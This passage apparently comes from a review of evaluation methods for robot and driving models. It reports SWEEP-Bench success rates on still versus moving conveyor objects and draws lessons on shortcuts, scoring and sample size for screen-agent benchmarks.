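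Across 128 starting conditions with two runs each, this error had a correlation of -0.81 with success. It averaged 6.7 millimetres when both runs succeeded and 55.1 when both failed. But in another comparison, turning one of the arm's joints by about seven degrees at the start reduced the error from 38.8 to 30.7 millimetres, while the number of successful runs fell from 106 to 52 of 128. Kim and colleagues caution that the new pose also changed the movements the arm had to make, so the lower error did not necessarily cause the failures.

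Some of the original correlation may exist because failure increases the error. In a smaller set of 20 runs, seven failed with the drawer still closed. At the end of those seven, the probe estimated that the drawer was 97 to 125 millimetres open, perhaps because the drawer is usually that far open by then. Early in the runs, before the arm had touched the drawer, the average error was lower in runs that failed (3.0 millimetres) than in those that succeeded (5.9 millimetres). Failure may also have inflated GraceBench's count of how often agents strayed.

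### Still and moving objects

*SWEEP-Bench* (Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026) found that robots handled still objects well but moving ones badly. Its simulator has 80 tasks on a conveyor belt at 13 speeds, and each task also has a version with the belt stopped. The table gives average success rates for four models, but the still-object scores for DynamicVLA and VLA-JEPA cover only 20 of the tasks.

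| Model | Still objects | Moving objects, current images only | Moving objects, with two earlier moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.9% | 46.1% | 40.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 76.6% | 9.5% | 35.9% |
| DynamicVLA | 65.5% | 12.0% | 51.5% |
| VLA-JEPA | 19.5% | 13.0% | 13.6% |

Both versions are interactive, so the gap between them is evidence about changing conditions, not about recordings. Motion isn't the only cause of the gap, because Honda and colleagues trained each model separately for the still objects, with about 1.8 times as many training steps, and a few of the still tasks differ in other ways.

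The ranking also changed. DynamicVLA was well behind π0.5 on still objects but 11 points ahead on moving ones when both models could see earlier images. A developer who tested only with still objects would have had little reason to choose DynamicVLA or to add earlier images.

Averaging results across speeds can hide why models fail. Six of the eight models that Honda and colleagues tested did best at medium speeds, because they tended to time their actions for the average speed in their training. At the slowest speed, 48% of these six models' runs failed because the robot acted before the object arrived. At the fastest speed, 69% failed because the robot acted too late.

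The simulator also pauses while a model decides what to do, so slow models aren't penalized, whereas a real conveyor keeps moving. Honda and colleagues ran 720 trials with a real robot, which kept moving while the model computed. At the speeds common to both tests, adding earlier images improved Fast-WAM's score by 7 points on the real robot and 21 in the simulator. The real test had only three tasks and gave partial credit, so the two gains are only roughly comparable.

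### What carries over to screen agents

Several of these lessons don't depend on physics:

- **Test for shortcuts.** Developers could run an agent on a recorded dataset with the screenshots hidden, giving it only the goal and earlier actions. A high score would mean that the dataset rewards guessing the usual next step, as nuScenes rewarded driving straight on.
- **Include situations that follow mistakes.** Side cameras and prepared views both improved predictions of driving. ColorBench already does something similar for phones by including agents' wrong turns.
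- **Score only what affects the outcome.** Scoring parts of a plan that the car never uses is like marking a phone agent down for selecting Saturday before the hour.
- **Compare many agents.** Driving researchers checked their offline scores against closed-loop results for 83 and 151 planners, whereas the comparisons for screen agents mostly involve between five and 13 models. A larger sample would be most useful if it included many agents of similar ability.

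Other findings depend on how cars and robots move. A small steering error is harmless at first but grows if the car doesn't correct it, while a tap a few pixels off usually either has no effect or changes the outcome immediately. NAVSIM can predict four seconds of driving because simple equations describe how a car moves, but no general equation gives the result of tapping a button.

Timing matters less on most screens than in driving, because a page such as a settings menu doesn't change while the agent thinks, although DynamicGUIBench includes exceptions. Phone agents can also undo many of their mistakes, which is not possible after a car crash. The ability to recover may therefore explain more of the difference in performance between phone agents than between driving planners, which would make recordings a worse guide to phone agents.
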